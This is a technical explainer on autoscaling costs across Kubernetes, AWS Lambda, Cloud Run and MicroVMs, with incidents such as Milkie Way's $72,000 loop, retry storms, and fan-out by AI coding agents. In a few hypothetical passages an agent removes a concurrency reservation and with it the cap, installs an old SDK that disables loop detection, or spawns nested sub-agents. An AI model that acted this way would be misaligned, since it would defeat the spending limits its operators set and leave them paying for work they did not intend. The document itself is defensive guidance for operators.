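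If the HPA scaled on CPU use instead of a queue, the larger request would cut the pod count from 100 to about 13. But the HPA waits five minutes before removing pods, and a node autoscaler might start dozens of machines in that time. A high minReplicas would keep the pod count high permanently.

Kubernetes also offers vertical autoscaling, which can raise a pod's requests without anyone editing them by adjusting them to the pod's past use. If an agent deploys code that uses more CPU, vertical autoscaling raises the requests over time, and the node autoscaler then supplies larger or additional machines.

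A limit on machines stops this. With 8-vCPU machines and Convox's default limit of 100 vCPU, Karpenter could run 12 machines, each with one enlarged worker, for $4.80 an hour in total, while the other 88 pods wait. The queue would clear far more slowly than before the change. That is probably a good tradeoff for an overnight batch, and the pending pods make the mistake visible by morning. A payment service might prefer to spend more on machines to keep its queue moving.

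### Limits that count machines of different sizes

All the machines in a Cluster Autoscaler node group are alike, so the group's largest possible capacity is its maximum number of machines multiplied by the size of each. Switching the group to a larger machine type raises that capacity even if the maximum number stays the same.

An AWS Auto Scaling group can mix machines of different sizes. AWS's *Configure an Auto Scaling group to use instance weights* lists five machine types, from 8 to 96 vCPU, that would all suit the same application. By default, each machine counts as one toward the group's maximum regardless of size, so a maximum of 10 allows anywhere from 80 to 960 vCPU, or $4 to $48 an hour at the price above. The total depends on the group's purchasing rules and which machines AWS has available.

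Counting in vCPU narrows the range. With weights equal to each type's vCPU and a maximum of 80, the group can still launch one machine too many, and AWS sets the hard limit at the desired capacity plus the largest weight. If the list includes the 96-vCPU type, that limit is 80 + 96 = 176 vCPU. Removing the 96-, 72- and 48-vCPU types lowers it to 80 + 16 = 96 vCPU. Short lists of similar machines reduce the overshoot. AWS advises a desired capacity at least two to three times the largest weight.

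The sample node pool in Karpenter's documentation allows machines of 4 to 32 vCPU and has limits of 10 nodes and 1,000 vCPU. Ten nodes can total at most 320 vCPU, so the node limit is the tighter one. If an agent edits the list to allow 96-vCPU machines, the same ten nodes can total 960 vCPU. A vCPU limit of 320 would prevent that increase.

A processor limit does little to control GPU spending, however, because a machine with several GPUs may have a modest number of vCPUs and cost many times as much as an ordinary machine with the same number. Karpenter accepts a separate GPU limit, which another of its examples sets at 2. Without one, a node pool whose rules admit GPU machines can use its whole vCPU allowance on them.

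### Machines that stay after the load has gone

Costs don't fall as soon as the queue empties. After the HPA's five-minute window, Cluster Autoscaler waits before it removes an idle node. Nebius, a cloud provider that runs Cluster Autoscaler for customers, gives this wait as 10 minutes in *Questions and answers about node group autoscaling in Managed Service for Kubernetes*. Nodes also stay for 10 minutes after any machine joins their group. Keeping the 100 machines through the five-minute window and the 10-minute wait costs $10, at $40 an hour for all of them.

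These waits become expensive when load keeps returning. If an agent queues a one-minute batch of work every 15 minutes, and each batch scales the workload to 100 pods, the machines are never idle for 10 minutes, so the company pays $960 a day for 96 minutes of work.

By default, Google Cloud's managed instance groups keep enough machines for the highest load of the past 10 minutes. Operators can set this period anywhere from zero to an hour. They can also limit how quickly a group shrinks, which protects services that take long to start. With Google's example limit of 20 machines per 30 minutes, a group that a runaway workload has expanded from 20 machines to 200 needs about four hours to return to 20, even if the extra load disappears immediately. It uses about 360 unneeded machine-hours in that time. Another setting lets a group grow but never shrink.

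AWS groups add machines if any thermostat-style policy calls for more and remove them only if all such policies call for fewer. If the metric stops arriving, for instance because the program publishing it has crashed, the group can't scale in either direction until data returns. A group that had grown to its maximum during a flood of work would therefore stay at that size.

Some pods block the removal of their node altogether. Cluster Autoscaler can't move a pod safely if nothing will recreate it elsewhere, so it leaves the node running. According to Red Hat, the blocking pods include:

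- pods that someone started on their own, without a Deployment or another controller to replace them;
- pods that keep data on the node's own disk (on GKE these stopped blocking removal in version 1.22);
- pods with an annotation that forbids eviction;
- pods whose workload has a strict disruption budget, a rule on how many of its pods may be down at once;
- pods that would fit on no other node.

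Agents often start single pods to test or debug something, and these fall into the first group. If an agent leaves behind a debugging pod that requests 0.1 vCPU on a 96-vCPU machine, the pod can keep the whole machine running at $4.80 an hour, or about $3,460 in a 30-day month. The GKE console shows the notice "Scale down blocked by pod" when this happens.

Oversized requests also keep idle machines running, because node autoscalers judge a node by what its pods request. If 100 idle workers each request 4 vCPU and each runs on its own 8-vCPU machine, the autoscaler treats all 100 machines as well used. It keeps them until the number of workers falls or someone corrects the request.

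Karpenter also tries to remove or replace underused machines, but the operator can limit how quickly it does so. Its sample configuration removes at most 10 percent of nodes at a time, and none between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. on weekdays, to avoid interrupting customers. Machines that a runaway workload added at 9:30 on a Tuesday morning would therefore stay until at least 5 p.m. Once Karpenter starts to empty a node, pods that block eviction can delay its removal further, up to a deadline of 48 hours in the sample.

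Deleting machines by hand may not reduce their number. An Auto Scaling group replaces deleted machines to maintain its desired capacity, and Google warns that Cluster Autoscaler can override manual changes to nodes. An operator has to reduce the pods or the desired capacity first. On GKE, lowering a node pool's maximum size stops it from growing, but the autoscaler then removes only the nodes it can safely empty, and it may give their pods up to an hour to shut down.

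## How serverless platforms scale with concurrent requests

On a serverless platform, the provider runs the machines and decides when to add capacity. AWS Lambda makes this decision for every request. It sends the request to an execution environment, an isolated copy of the function with its own memory, and starts a new environment if all the existing ones are busy. The HPA, by contrast, compares a metric with a target every 15 seconds. A Lambda function that becomes slower needs more environments even if its traffic stays the same, because each request keeps its environment busy for longer.

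### One environment per request

AWS illustrates the rule with ten requests to one function. The first five arrive before any of them has finished, so Lambda starts five environments. Three of these are free again when the next three requests arrive, so Lambda reuses them. All five are busy when the ninth request arrives, so Lambda starts a sixth. The tenth request goes to an environment that has just become free. If each request had arrived after the previous one finished, a single environment could have handled all ten.

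The number of environments a function needs comes from a short formula:

concurrency = average requests per second × average duration in seconds

A function that receives 100 requests a second and takes half a second to handle each one needs 50 environments. If the traffic doubles and each request takes half as long, it still needs 50.

### A slow call in a fast function

Suppose a function looks up the status of a customer's order. It receives 20 requests a second and takes 0.2 seconds to handle each one, so it needs a concurrency of 20 × 0.2 = 4. An agent then adds a call to a language model, which takes 30 seconds to turn the status into a friendly message. The function now needs a concurrency of 20 × 30.2 = 604. The change may take only a few lines of code and leave every scaling setting as it was. Concurrency rises by 20 a second for about 30 seconds, then levels off.

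The agent could test the new version and still miss this, because a test that sends one request at a time uses one environment both before and after the change. The test would show only that the answer takes 30 seconds longer.

Adding the model call cuts the traffic needed to fill the account's default limit of 1,000 concurrent executions from 5,000 requests a second to 33. AWS's charge of $0.20 per million requests still comes to about 35 cents a day for this function. But AWS also charges for the memory each request occupies and for how long, and that part of the bill grows 151-fold, even though the function spends nearly all the added time waiting for the model's answer.

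The formula uses averages, so even occasional slow requests raise concurrency. If the function calls the model for only one request in ten, the average duration is 3.2 seconds and the concurrency is 64. Concurrency also depends on the speed of the model, which another company runs. If the model takes 60 seconds, the version that calls it for every request needs a concurrency of 1,204, which is over the default limit. Lambda can stop some functions that trigger themselves in a loop, but that protection doesn't apply here because this function doesn't loop.

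### What a timeout limits

A function's timeout is the longest that Lambda lets one request run. Multiplying the request rate by the timeout gives the highest concurrency the function can need, even if every call hangs. At 20 requests a second with a 10-second timeout, the order function would need a concurrency of at most 200. But every model call would fail, and an agent that sees timeout errors may well raise the timeout to the maximum.

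AWS doubled Lambda's maximum timeout from 15 to 30 minutes in November 2026. InfoQ's *AWS Lambda Doubles Its Timeout to 30 Minutes* (2026) reports that the new limit applies in all commercial Regions without opt-in, after eight years at 15 minutes. AWS lists doubled concurrency at the same request rate as one of the drawbacks. If one request arrives per second and each runs for 15 minutes, the function needs a concurrency of 900, which is within the default concurrency limit. If each runs for 30 minutes, it needs 1,800, which exceeds that limit.

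If every call of the order function hangs, the function uses up the 1,000 executions in 50 seconds, whether the maximum duration is 15 or 30 minutes. After the traffic stops, the new maximum lets the stuck requests run for up to 30 minutes instead of 15, so 1,000 of them can use about 500 environment-hours instead of 250.

The longer timeout also affects queues. When a worker takes a message from SQS, AWS's queue service, SQS hides it from other workers for a set period. InfoQ puts that period at three hours for a 30-minute function. If the worker crashes, the message may reappear long after an engineer has checked the queue and found no messages waiting.

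Lambda's durable functions can wait without holding an environment. They save their progress, stop, and continue later, for example when a person approves a step. AWS says that they use no concurrency during these waits and that on-demand functions incur no compute charges while suspended. If the order function could send its question to the model, suspend, and resume when the answer arrived, its concurrency would stay close to 4.

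The concurrency limit therefore doesn't cap the number of open durable jobs. AWS's *Lambda quotas* allows 5 million running durable executions per Region by default, and 10 million in three large Regions. At the default rate of 3,000 starts a second, an agent could start 100,000 jobs in about half a minute, all set to resume at nine the next morning. They would cost little overnight, then compete with customers' requests for the same 1,000 concurrent executions.

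### How fast and how far Lambda grows

Each AWS Lambda function can almost certainly add 1,000 execution environments every ten seconds. AWS's concurrency guide states this rule, although an example earlier on the same page uses 500. AWS repeats the 1,000 figure in its list of quotas and in *Lambda scaling behavior*, and AWS (2023) gave it when the current rate took effect. Before then, a whole account could add up to 3,000 environments in the first minute and 500 a minute afterwards.

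At the default account limit, one function can fill the whole pool in 10 seconds. With a limit of 10,000, a single function would take 100 seconds, but ten functions scaling up at once could fill the pool in 10 seconds because the scaling rate applies to each function separately.

Lambda's shared pool is a better cap than maxReplicas in one respect. Twenty test copies of a Kubernetes service can each grow to their own maximum, but twenty Lambda functions in one Region share 1,000 concurrent executions. Each Region has its own pool, however, so an agent that deploys the copies in five Regions can use 5,000. AWS will also raise the limit to tens of thousands on request. New accounts start with a lower limit, which AWS raises automatically as use grows.

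Like maxReplicas, the concurrency limit caps the number of copies, whatever their size. An operator can give a function 128 MB to 10,240 MB of memory, and Lambda allocates processor power in proportion, with one vCPU at 1,769 MB. A thousand environments have 125 GB of memory in total at the smallest setting, and 10,000 GB and about 5,800 vCPUs at the largest. Raising the memory often makes a slow function faster, but an agent that does this also raises the function's maximum spending per second. For the order function, the extra memory would be wasted, because more processor power doesn't make the model answer sooner.

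### Reserved and provisioned concurrency

Suppose traffic to the order function doubles to 40 requests a second, which raises the concurrency it needs to 1,208. A payment function in the same account handles 10 requests a second in 0.2 seconds each, so it needs a concurrency of only 2. Neither function has reserved concurrency, so they share the account's Lambda limit of 1,000, which is less than the 1,210 they need together.

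Lambda refuses any request that arrives while the pool is full, whichever function it is for, so the payment function loses requests even though it needs almost none of the pool. If requests arrive at random and nobody retries, payments, order lookups and every other function without a reservation each lose about one in six requests.

Reserved concurrency can solve this in two ways. If the operator reserves 10 for the payment function, its requests succeed again, but the order function can still fill the remaining 990 and the bill stays near its peak. If the operator reserves 100 for the order function, that function can't use more than 100, which leaves 900 for everything else. The order function completes only about 3 of its 40 requests a second, but this limit seems the right choice for a friendly status message. The operator can also make both reservations.

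Lambda always keeps 100 concurrent executions for functions without a reservation, so an account with the default limit can reserve at most 900 in total.

Provisioned concurrency in AWS Lambda keeps a chosen number of environments started and ready, so requests don't wait for a cold start, the delay while Lambda loads a new environment.

| | Reserved concurrency | Provisioned concurrency |
|---|---|---|
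| Purpose | guarantees capacity and caps it | removes the start-up delay |
| Once the function reaches the set number | Lambda throttles it | it goes on growing from the shared pool, unless it also has a reservation |
| Charge | none | for the whole time the setting is on |

If someone asks an agent to limit a function to 50 concurrent requests and the agent sets provisioned concurrency to 50 instead of reserved concurrency, the function can still scale until it uses up the account's concurrency pool. The company also pays to keep 50 environments ready day and night.

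If a Lambda function's reserved and provisioned concurrency are set to the same number, every request runs on a ready environment, but Lambda throttles the function's unpublished version so that it can't run at all. Developers usually edit and test that version. An agent testing its latest change would see throttling errors with no traffic to explain them, and might remove the reservation to get rid of them, which would also remove the cap.

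### What happens to throttled requests

The effect of throttling depends on how the request reached Lambda. A caller waiting for an answer gets an error immediately. For asynchronous calls, where the caller doesn't wait, AWS says Lambda can absorb a reasonable burst for roughly 15 to 30 minutes before it rejects events. S3, AWS's file storage service, may keep rejected events and retry them for 24 hours. Lambda retries events from data streams until they succeed or the data expires.

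Throttling can therefore postpone work that the operator would rather cancel. If an agent writes 200,000 small files to a storage folder that triggers a function, a reservation of 20 limits the function to 20 environments, and many of the events wait in a queue. At two seconds per file, the environments need more than five and a half hours to process all the files. The cap slows spending, but the operator still has to turn off the trigger to avoid paying to process the files.

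Lambda's limit on requests per second applies only to synchronous calls, which wait for an answer, so very short asynchronous functions can run far more than 10,000 times a second without exceeding the default concurrency.

### Platforms on which requests share an environment

The number of environments rises from 4 to 604 because each Lambda environment handles only one request at a time. Newer kinds of Lambda function and other serverless products let requests share an environment. AWS now calls the original kind of Lambda function Event Functions, to distinguish them from Web Functions, which run websites and similar services.

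A Web Function's environment takes up to 64 requests at once by default, and the operator can choose any number from 1 to 128. The number of environments is then the concurrency divided by the requests per environment. For the order function with its model call, that gives:

| Where the function runs | Requests per environment | Environments for 604 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Event Function | 1 | 604 |
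| Web Function, lowest setting | 1 | 604 |
| Web Function, default | 64 | 10 |
| Web Function, highest setting | 128 | 5 |

Waiting also costs little, because AWS charges for the processor time the code uses and for the environment's memory, which many requests share. The default 30-second timeout would cut off the 30.2-second requests, so an agent would have to raise it. If the agent also lowers the number of requests per environment to 1, perhaps because the code mixes up data from different customers, the function needs 604 environments again.

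AWS sets no maximum number of environments for a Web Function by default, so only the account's quota of 2,000 vCPU per Region applies. At 2 vCPU each, that allows 1,000 environments, which could handle 64,000 requests at once. An operator can set a maximum between 2 and 10,000, but Lambda enforces it separately in each Region, so a maximum of 50 allows 200 environments across four Regions. In an emergency, an operator can quickly block all traffic to the endpoint by setting its rate limit to 0.

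Google Cloud Run also lets requests share an instance, and the operator sets both the maximum number of instances and the number of requests each may take at once. With 100 instances taking 80 requests each, a service can handle up to 8,000 requests at once, and the order function would need 8 instances for its 604. If an agent lowers the limit per instance from 80 to 1, the same 100 instances can handle only 100 requests at once, so most of the 604 have to wait or fail. Raising the maximum to 604 instances would fix the errors but cost many times more. Cloud Run can briefly exceed its maximum number of instances in a sudden surge, so a service in front of a small database needs a maximum somewhat below what the database can handle.

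In Microsoft's Azure Functions, the maximum number of instances depends on the hosting plan, so moving an application to another plan can raise its limit without any change to the code. On several plans, operators can also set a lower limit for an application, and a team that relies on the plan's limit should set one.

### Lambda on machines in the customer's account

AWS (2025) introduced Lambda Managed Instances in November 2025. They run Event Functions on virtual machines in the customer's account, while AWS starts, updates and replaces the machines. One environment can handle several requests at a time. According to AWS's *Lambda Managed Instances*, the service adds capacity when processor use rises or when environments approach their limit on concurrent requests. A function that mostly waits for a model to respond uses little processor time, so the number of concurrent requests would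 probably trigger its scaling.

Lambda Managed Instances scale up much more slowly than ordinary Lambda functions. By default, they keep up with traffic that doubles within five minutes, and they may refuse requests while new machines start. At that pace, going from 10 environments to 1,000 takes over half an hour, compared with ten seconds on ordinary Lambda. AWS recommends the service for steady, predictable traffic. The slower scaling also gives people time to notice a runaway workload.

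The main cap is the maximum number of vCPUs on the capacity provider, the pool of machines that one or more functions share. Each function can also have a minimum and a maximum number of environments. Since May 2026, AWS (2026) has let operators change those two numbers on a schedule, for example to raise them before business hours. A schedule can raise a safe maximum overnight, so anyone checking a cap has to read the schedules too.

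Without traffic, the function shrinks only to its minimum, which a schedule can set to zero. Publishing a function on a new capacity provider starts three machines by default, so an agent that tests 20 versions and creates a capacity provider for each starts 60 machines. Many may keep running after the tests end, and the company still pays for them. The console hides these machines by default, and an operator can't shut them down directly but has to delete their capacity provider.

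A single environment on Managed Instances can do more work, and run longer jobs, than one on ordinary Lambda. In March 2026 AWS (2026) raised the maximum size to 32 GB of memory and 16 vCPU. In September AWS (2026) raised the maximum run time to 90 minutes for asynchronous calls and for calls triggered by sources such as queues. Synchronous calls are limited to 30 minutes, the same as for ordinary functions. If each job takes 90 minutes, one request every five seconds leads to 1,080 jobs in progress at once.

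AWS Lambda added GPUs in November 2026. InfoQ's *AWS Lambda Now Runs GPU Inference with 48 Concurrent Invocations* (2026) reports that functions can now run a model themselves, with up to 48 requests sharing one copy of it on one GPU. AWS charges the price of the machine plus 9.75 percent. If the order function ran its own model at the same speed, its 604 simultaneous requests would need at least 13 GPUs. Early testers waited eight minutes to publish a function, so an agent working through a list of small fixes would probably publish less often than it does with ordinary functions.

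### MicroVMs for code that agents write

AWS launched Lambda MicroVMs in June 2026 as small virtual machines for running code written by users or AI systems (AWS, 2026). Each user, session or job gets its own machine, so faulty or hostile code can't reach another customer's data. A machine can have up to 16 vCPU and 32 GB of memory. The application starts each machine with an explicit request, rather than having it start automatically in response to traffic. It can also suspend a machine and resume it later with its memory and files intact.

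The concurrency formula applies here too, with sessions in place of requests. A coding service that starts one session a minute has 480 open at once if each keeps its MicroVM for the full 8 hours that AWS allows, but only 10 if each lasts ten minutes. The number depends heavily on whether anything closes a session when the agent finishes.

The limit on simultaneous sessions is a quota on memory. By default, an account can allocate 400 GB per Region across all its MicroVMs, or 1,024 GB in four large Regions, and AWS describes this quota as "burstable up to four times". The lower quota allows 200 sessions at 2 GB each, but an agent that configures the sessions can raise that to 400 by choosing 1 GB or cut it to 50 by choosing 8 GB. A company that wants a fixed number of sessions therefore has to control the memory setting as well as the quota, or count sessions in its own application.

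An account can start five MicroVMs a second by default, so filling a quota of 400 one-gigabyte machines takes 80 seconds. That is slower than ordinary Lambda but still too fast for a person to step in. Shutting them all down at ten a second takes about 40 seconds.

Lambda's 8-hour limit on a MicroVM includes suspended time. It stops an abandoned session from running all weekend, although a program could get around it by starting a new MicroVM whenever one ends. An idle policy can reduce the running time. In the example in AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control*, Lambda suspends a MicroVM after 15 minutes without activity and resumes it when the next request arrives. A monitoring agent that checks each session every ten minutes would probably prevent all of them from suspending.

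MicroVMs and functions also count against separate quotas. Code inside a MicroVM can call Lambda functions if the company gives it access, and the memory quota doesn't limit the number of calls. If 200 open sessions average five calls in progress each, they fill the account's default pool of 1,000 concurrent executions.

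## Loops, retries and fan-out that create their own load

A workload can also create its own load. For example, a Lambda function might make a thumbnail of every picture a customer uploads to a storage folder. If an agent edits the function to save the thumbnails in the same folder, each thumbnail triggers the function again, and a single upload keeps the function running until someone notices.

### How many calls each call starts

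Whether a loop grows depends on k, the average number of new calls that each call starts. This is a branching process, a model also used for epidemics.

If each call triggers k more calls on average and k is below 1, the loop dies out. One outside request then leads to 1 ÷ (1 − k) calls on average, so k = 0.5 gives 2 calls, 0.9 gives 10 and 0.99 gives 100. A queue worker that puts failed tasks back in the queue has a k equal to its failure rate. If a bad change raises that rate from 50 to 90 percent, the same incoming work causes five times as many calls.

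When k is exactly 1, as with the picture function, the loop never ends and its cost per hour stays constant. A loop of one-second calls occupies a single environment, so no concurrency limit stops it, but it makes 86,400 calls a day. If each call used a language model at a hypothetical price of one cent, the model calls would cost $864 a day.

When each call triggers more than one new call (k > 1), every round is larger than the last. If the function saves two copies of every picture, one upload leads to 2 calls, then 4, then 8. If each call takes one second, the calls fill the account's default pool of 1,000 concurrent executions after about ten seconds.

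From then on the pool finishes 1,000 calls a second, and those calls start 2,000 more. The backlog grows by 1,000 calls a second and reaches 3.6 million after an hour. Even if an engineer then fixes the code so that no call starts another, the pool needs a second hour at full cost to clear the backlog, unless the engineer deletes it.

### The Milkie Way runaway

The startup Milkie Way built a loop of this kind in March 2020, with no AI agent involved, as its founder recounts in *How we accidentally burned $ 72,000 in two hours*. The company was collecting web pages to fill its new notification service, but its scraper kept hitting the nine-minute timeout of Google's Cloud Functions. The team moved the scraper to Cloud Run and gave every page its own request. An instance read one page, then sent a new request to the same service for each link it found.

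In this design, k is the number of links on a page. The program had no stopping rule and didn't check whether it had already read a page, so two pages that linked to each other could keep it running. The team had also left Cloud Run at its defaults of up to 1,000 instances with 80 requests each, which allowed 80,000 requests at once.

The founder had set a billing budget of $7, and the database, Google's Firebase, was on a free plan. The team made a few requests by hand and left the program running. The next day the founder found e-mails from Google saying that Firebase had moved to a paid plan automatically, the project had passed its budget, and a charge to the company's card, which had a $100 limit, had failed. The bill was then about $5,000. It reached $15,000 five minutes later and stopped just under $72,000 after two hours. Google's billing ran about a day behind, so the rising total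 probably reflected earlier use.

The instances ran for a total of 16,022 hours in about a day, an average of roughly 670 at a time. They made 116 billion database reads, which cost $69,600 at 6 cents per 100,000 reads and accounted for nearly the whole bill. The work had continued in the background, on services that nobody had deleted, after the team thought the test was over.

The founder estimates that a maximum of 2 instances would have made the cost 500 times lower, or about $144. That is roughly right for one day, but the loop would have kept costing about $200 a day until someone found it. The founder also thinks that nobody would have noticed the bill if each instance had taken one request at a time. Dividing the bill by 80 still leaves about $900, a lot for a project with a $7 budget. Google cancelled the charge after reading the company's incident report.

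*My $5/month Cloudflare bill hit $4,868 because of an infinite loop* (Schram, 2026) describes a similar, more recent case. Because of two bugs, two of Schram's workers, which are serverless functions on Cloudflare, wrote billions of rows to Cloudflare's D1 database in January 2026. In both cases, most of the cost came from the database rather than the functions. Limiting instances reduces such a bill only indirectly, by slowing the calls.

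### How Lambda stops a loop

AWS Lambda has a feature against loops, which is free and on by default. Puthran, Murari and Shrikhande, in *Detecting and stopping recursive loops in AWS Lambda functions*, give the example of a function that takes orders from one SQS queue and should write the processed orders to another. Because of a configuration error, it writes them back to the first queue. Lambda detects the loop as follows:

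1. The message reaches the function with a tracing header, a short piece of text that travels with it. The header holds a code for the function and a count of how many times this event has invoked it.
2. The function writes its result to the wrong queue through the AWS SDK, the library that programs use to call AWS services. The new message carries the header, with the count raised by one.
3. The new message invokes the function again, and the count keeps rising.
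4. After about 16 invocations, Lambda refuses the next one and records it in a metric called RecursiveInvocationsDropped.
5. SQS offers the refused message again until it reaches the queue's limit on delivery attempts. It then moves the message to a dead-letter queue, which holds messages that no worker could process. Lambda doesn't count these repeated deliveries as part of the loop.

One misdirected order therefore causes about 16 calls. But each new order starts its own count, so 100 orders a second cause about 1,600 calls a second while orders keep arriving. When a function takes several messages in one batch, Lambda uses the highest count among them and rejects the whole batch if that count is too high, so ordinary orders can end up in the dead-letter queue along with a looping one.

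Detection works only if every service in the loop supports it (Ngai and Murari, *AWS Lambda introduces recursive loop detection APIs*). AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* lists support for SQS, the notification service SNS, S3 storage, custom event buses in EventBridge (a service that routes events), and functions that invoke each other directly. AWS (2024) added S3 in October 2024, and before then the picture function would have kept looping. AWS (2026) extended the feature to all commercial Regions on 31 August 2026.

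Lambda doesn't detect loops through other services. AWS gives DynamoDB, its key-value database, as an example. If an agent writes a function that runs whenever a table changes, and the function updates the same table, Lambda won't stop the loop.

The function must also use a recent enough SDK, such as version 1.24.46 or later of the Python library boto3. Some Lambda runtimes include an SDK that may be too old. An agent that installs an older version to fix a compatibility problem can disable the detection without changing any Lambda setting. A scraper like Milkie Way's would probably escape detection too, because it calls itself through ordinary web requests rather than the SDK.

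Lambda updates the metric as soon as it stops a call, but the e-mail and the dashboard notice can take up to 3.5 hours. Lambda sends at most one e-mail per function every 24 hours, and it goes to the account's main and operations contacts, who may know nothing about the agent. Teams can set an alarm on the metric to find out sooner.

Engineers can turn off loop detection for a single function, which also stops the metric and any alarm based on it. According to Ngai and Murari, customers previously had to ask AWS Support to turn it off for the whole account. Some agent systems have a good reason to turn it off, because a function that runs one agent step and then queues the next for itself is a loop by design, and Lambda stops it after about 16 steps. Many tasks need more steps than that, so teams are likely to turn detection off for the functions in which an agent could loop indefinitely.

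### A depth limit does not limit breadth

The limit of 16 applies to the length of a chain. If every call starts k more and each branch keeps its own count, one trigger can cause (kⁿ − 1) ÷ (k − 1) calls over n levels. The table uses 16 levels and a hypothetical price of one cent per call, which could be a short request to a language model.

| Calls started by each call (k) | Calls from one trigger | Cost at one cent each |
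|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | $0.16 |
| 1.5 | about 1,300 | $13 |
| 2 | 65,535 | $655 |
| 3 | about 21.5 million | $215,000 |

If each call takes one second and the default pool allows 1,000 concurrent calls, the calls for k = 2 finish in just over a minute. The calls for k = 3 take about six hours, which gives someone time to step in.

AWS doesn't explain how it counts when one call sends several messages, so the table assumes that each message gets its own count, one higher than that of the call that sent it. The description by Puthran and colleagues supports this. The count is stored in each event, so two messages sent by a call with a count of 5 should both have a count of 6. The rule about using the highest count in a batch also makes sense only if messages can have different counts.

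AWS's definition of a chain covers all invocations "caused by the same triggering event", which could mean that the limit of 16 invocations applies to all branches together. Separate counts are much more likely, because a shared total would need a central counter that every branch updates, and AWS doesn't mention one. A team can check by changing the function in Puthran and colleagues' sample application to write two messages back instead of one, with its reserved concurrency set to 10 for safety. If one starting message leads to far more than 16 invocations, each branch has its own count.

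Developers can limit breadth in their own code by passing each call an allowance instead of a count. The first call gets an allowance of, say, 100 calls. It uses one and divides the other 99 among the calls it starts, so three new calls get 33 each. The total can't exceed 100, however many branches there are.

### Retry storms

Clients that retry failed calls add load when the service is least able to handle it. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), by Bronson and colleagues, describes outages in which a trigger, such as a burst of traffic, overloads a system, and a side effect of the overload, such as retries, keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone.

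*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Some background work temporarily cuts its capacity to 600. Requests fail, clients send them again, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the background work ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load stays at 1,400, so the overload continues.

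The storm persists only if the service wastes its capacity. When requests wait in a long queue, many clients give up and send them again, but the service still processes the abandoned requests. If the service instead throttles the excess requests immediately, and clients retry each refused request once, the load rises only to about 965 requests a second. Once capacity is back at 1,000, the service can answer all of them, so the load falls back to 700 and the storm ends.

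An autoscaler can help if the service itself is the bottleneck. If each replica handles 100 requests a second, 7 replicas cover the normal load and the storm needs 14. With a maximum of 20, the autoscaler can add enough replicas to clear the storm and remove them some minutes later. A maximum of 10 limits the bill, but the service stays overloaded until someone reduces the load.

Extra replicas don't help when the bottleneck is a database that all of them share, and they may make things worse by sending it more queries. They also don't help when calls fail because a password has expired. In those cases the operator has to stop the retries or turn traffic away until the backlog is gone. Limiting the share of retries can prevent the problem. If retries are capped at 10 percent of normal requests, the load in the example rises to 770, which is below the service's capacity.

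Retries also multiply when several layers of software each repeat failed calls. If an application, the service it calls and the library that reaches the database each make up to four attempts, one failing request can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts at the database.

Huang and colleagues attribute 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade to metastable failures. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), by Amazon employees, describes them as rare and says existing safeguards prevent or soften the vast majority of failures in the public cloud. Both can be true, because few failures become major outages. Brooker (2021) considers the 2021 paper important but thinks it overstates its novelty, since the problem was already known in control engineering, health care and operations research. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) proposes a simple model for predicting whether a particular system can get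 stuck in this way.

### Agents that repeat and delegate work

An ordinary program retries by a fixed rule, such as three more attempts with increasingly long pauses, but an agent chooses what to do after each failure. It may repeat the call, change a parameter or write a script that keeps trying. If the agent calls a failing tool ten times through a library that makes four attempts per call, it sends 40 requests, because the library's limit resets with each call.

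These retries cost money even if the failing service is free, because the agent usually resends its whole context to the model, and model providers charge by the token, a unit of text. Mojabi, who ran an agent on Anthropic's Opus model, describes about 20 retries of more than 60,000 tokens each, which used up his daily budget within minutes and produced no output. The loop had no retry limit and sent no alert, so he found out from Anthropic's usage dashboard.

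Agents that message each other can also form a loop. If two agents answer every message, each message triggers one reply (k = 1) and the conversation never ends by itself, as when two out-of-office auto-replies trigger each other. In a group chat where four agents all answer every message from the others, k is 3. Having agents answer only when addressed by name lowers k, provided they don't name several colleagues in each reply.

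The best-known cost figure for a runaway agent loop, $47,000, is unreliable. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes it to a company called GetOnStack, but the weekly costs it lists add up to $25,658. It also warns that the story promotes GetOnStack's own product. *Claude Code v2.1.172*, an unofficial post about Anthropic's coding agent, gives the same figure for a different case, a code-quality project with 23 sub-agents.

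An orchestrator is an agent that divides a job among other agents, called sub-agents. The model usually chooses the fan-out, which is the number of new tasks one task starts. In Claude Code, Claude decides when to delegate by reading each sub-agent's description, according to Anthropic's documentation. The same request can therefore start two sub-agents one day and ten on another. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that delegated work accounted for a substantial part of the runtime in some workloads.

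Sub-agents can now start their own sub-agents. claudefa.st's *Nested subagents*, an unofficial guide, reports that this became possible in version 2.1.172 of Claude Code, while the official documentation still said it was impossible. The unofficial post about that version gives a depth limit of five levels. Five levels hold 363 sub-agents if every agent starts three others, and 3,905 if every agent starts five. If each of the 363 then tests a service with ten parallel requests, the service receives up to 3,630 requests at once, more than three times Lambda's default limit.

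### Bursts in agents' own resource use

Agents also use computing capacity in bursts, mostly when they run tools. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured coding agents and found that 98.5 percent of their memory bursts happened during tool calls. Running tests or installing software raised memory use to between 500 MB and 2 GB before it fell back. The largest change was 2.9 GB within one second, and the HPA's 15-second cycle is far too slow to respond to that.

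*Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that peak memory in coding tasks was two to four times the average. In web-search tasks and in tasks that answer questions from stored documents, the peak was within 1 percent of the average, because the tools stay loaded between requests. An operator can therefore size a search agent's pods from average memory use, but a coding agent needs a much larger memory request or room to burst.

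If 100 coding agents each use 0.5 GB of memory on average and 2 GB at their peak, requesting enough for the peak reserves 200 GB for an average use of 50 GB. Setting the limit near the average saves money, but Kubernetes stops programs that exceed their memory limit. An agent whose test run is stopped this way may start it again, use the same amount of memory and fail again.

Fan-out can make bursts from different agents coincide, although operators often count on them to even out. *AgentLens* (2026), a comparison of frameworks for building agents, found that AutoGen tends to issue tool calls early in a run and execute them at the same time when the model returns several together. An orchestrator that starts 20 sub-agents on the same project may have the same effect, because each is likely to begin by installing the same software. At 2 GB each, they need 40 GB within a few seconds, and they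 free most of it before a node autoscaler could add a machine.

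## Hostile traffic that makes an autoscaler spend

The loops and retries described so far began with mistakes, but an outsider can also raise a company's bill on purpose by sending requests that make its autoscaler add capacity. The attacker needs no access to the cloud account, because an autoscaler responds to load regardless of who sends it.

### From outage to invoice

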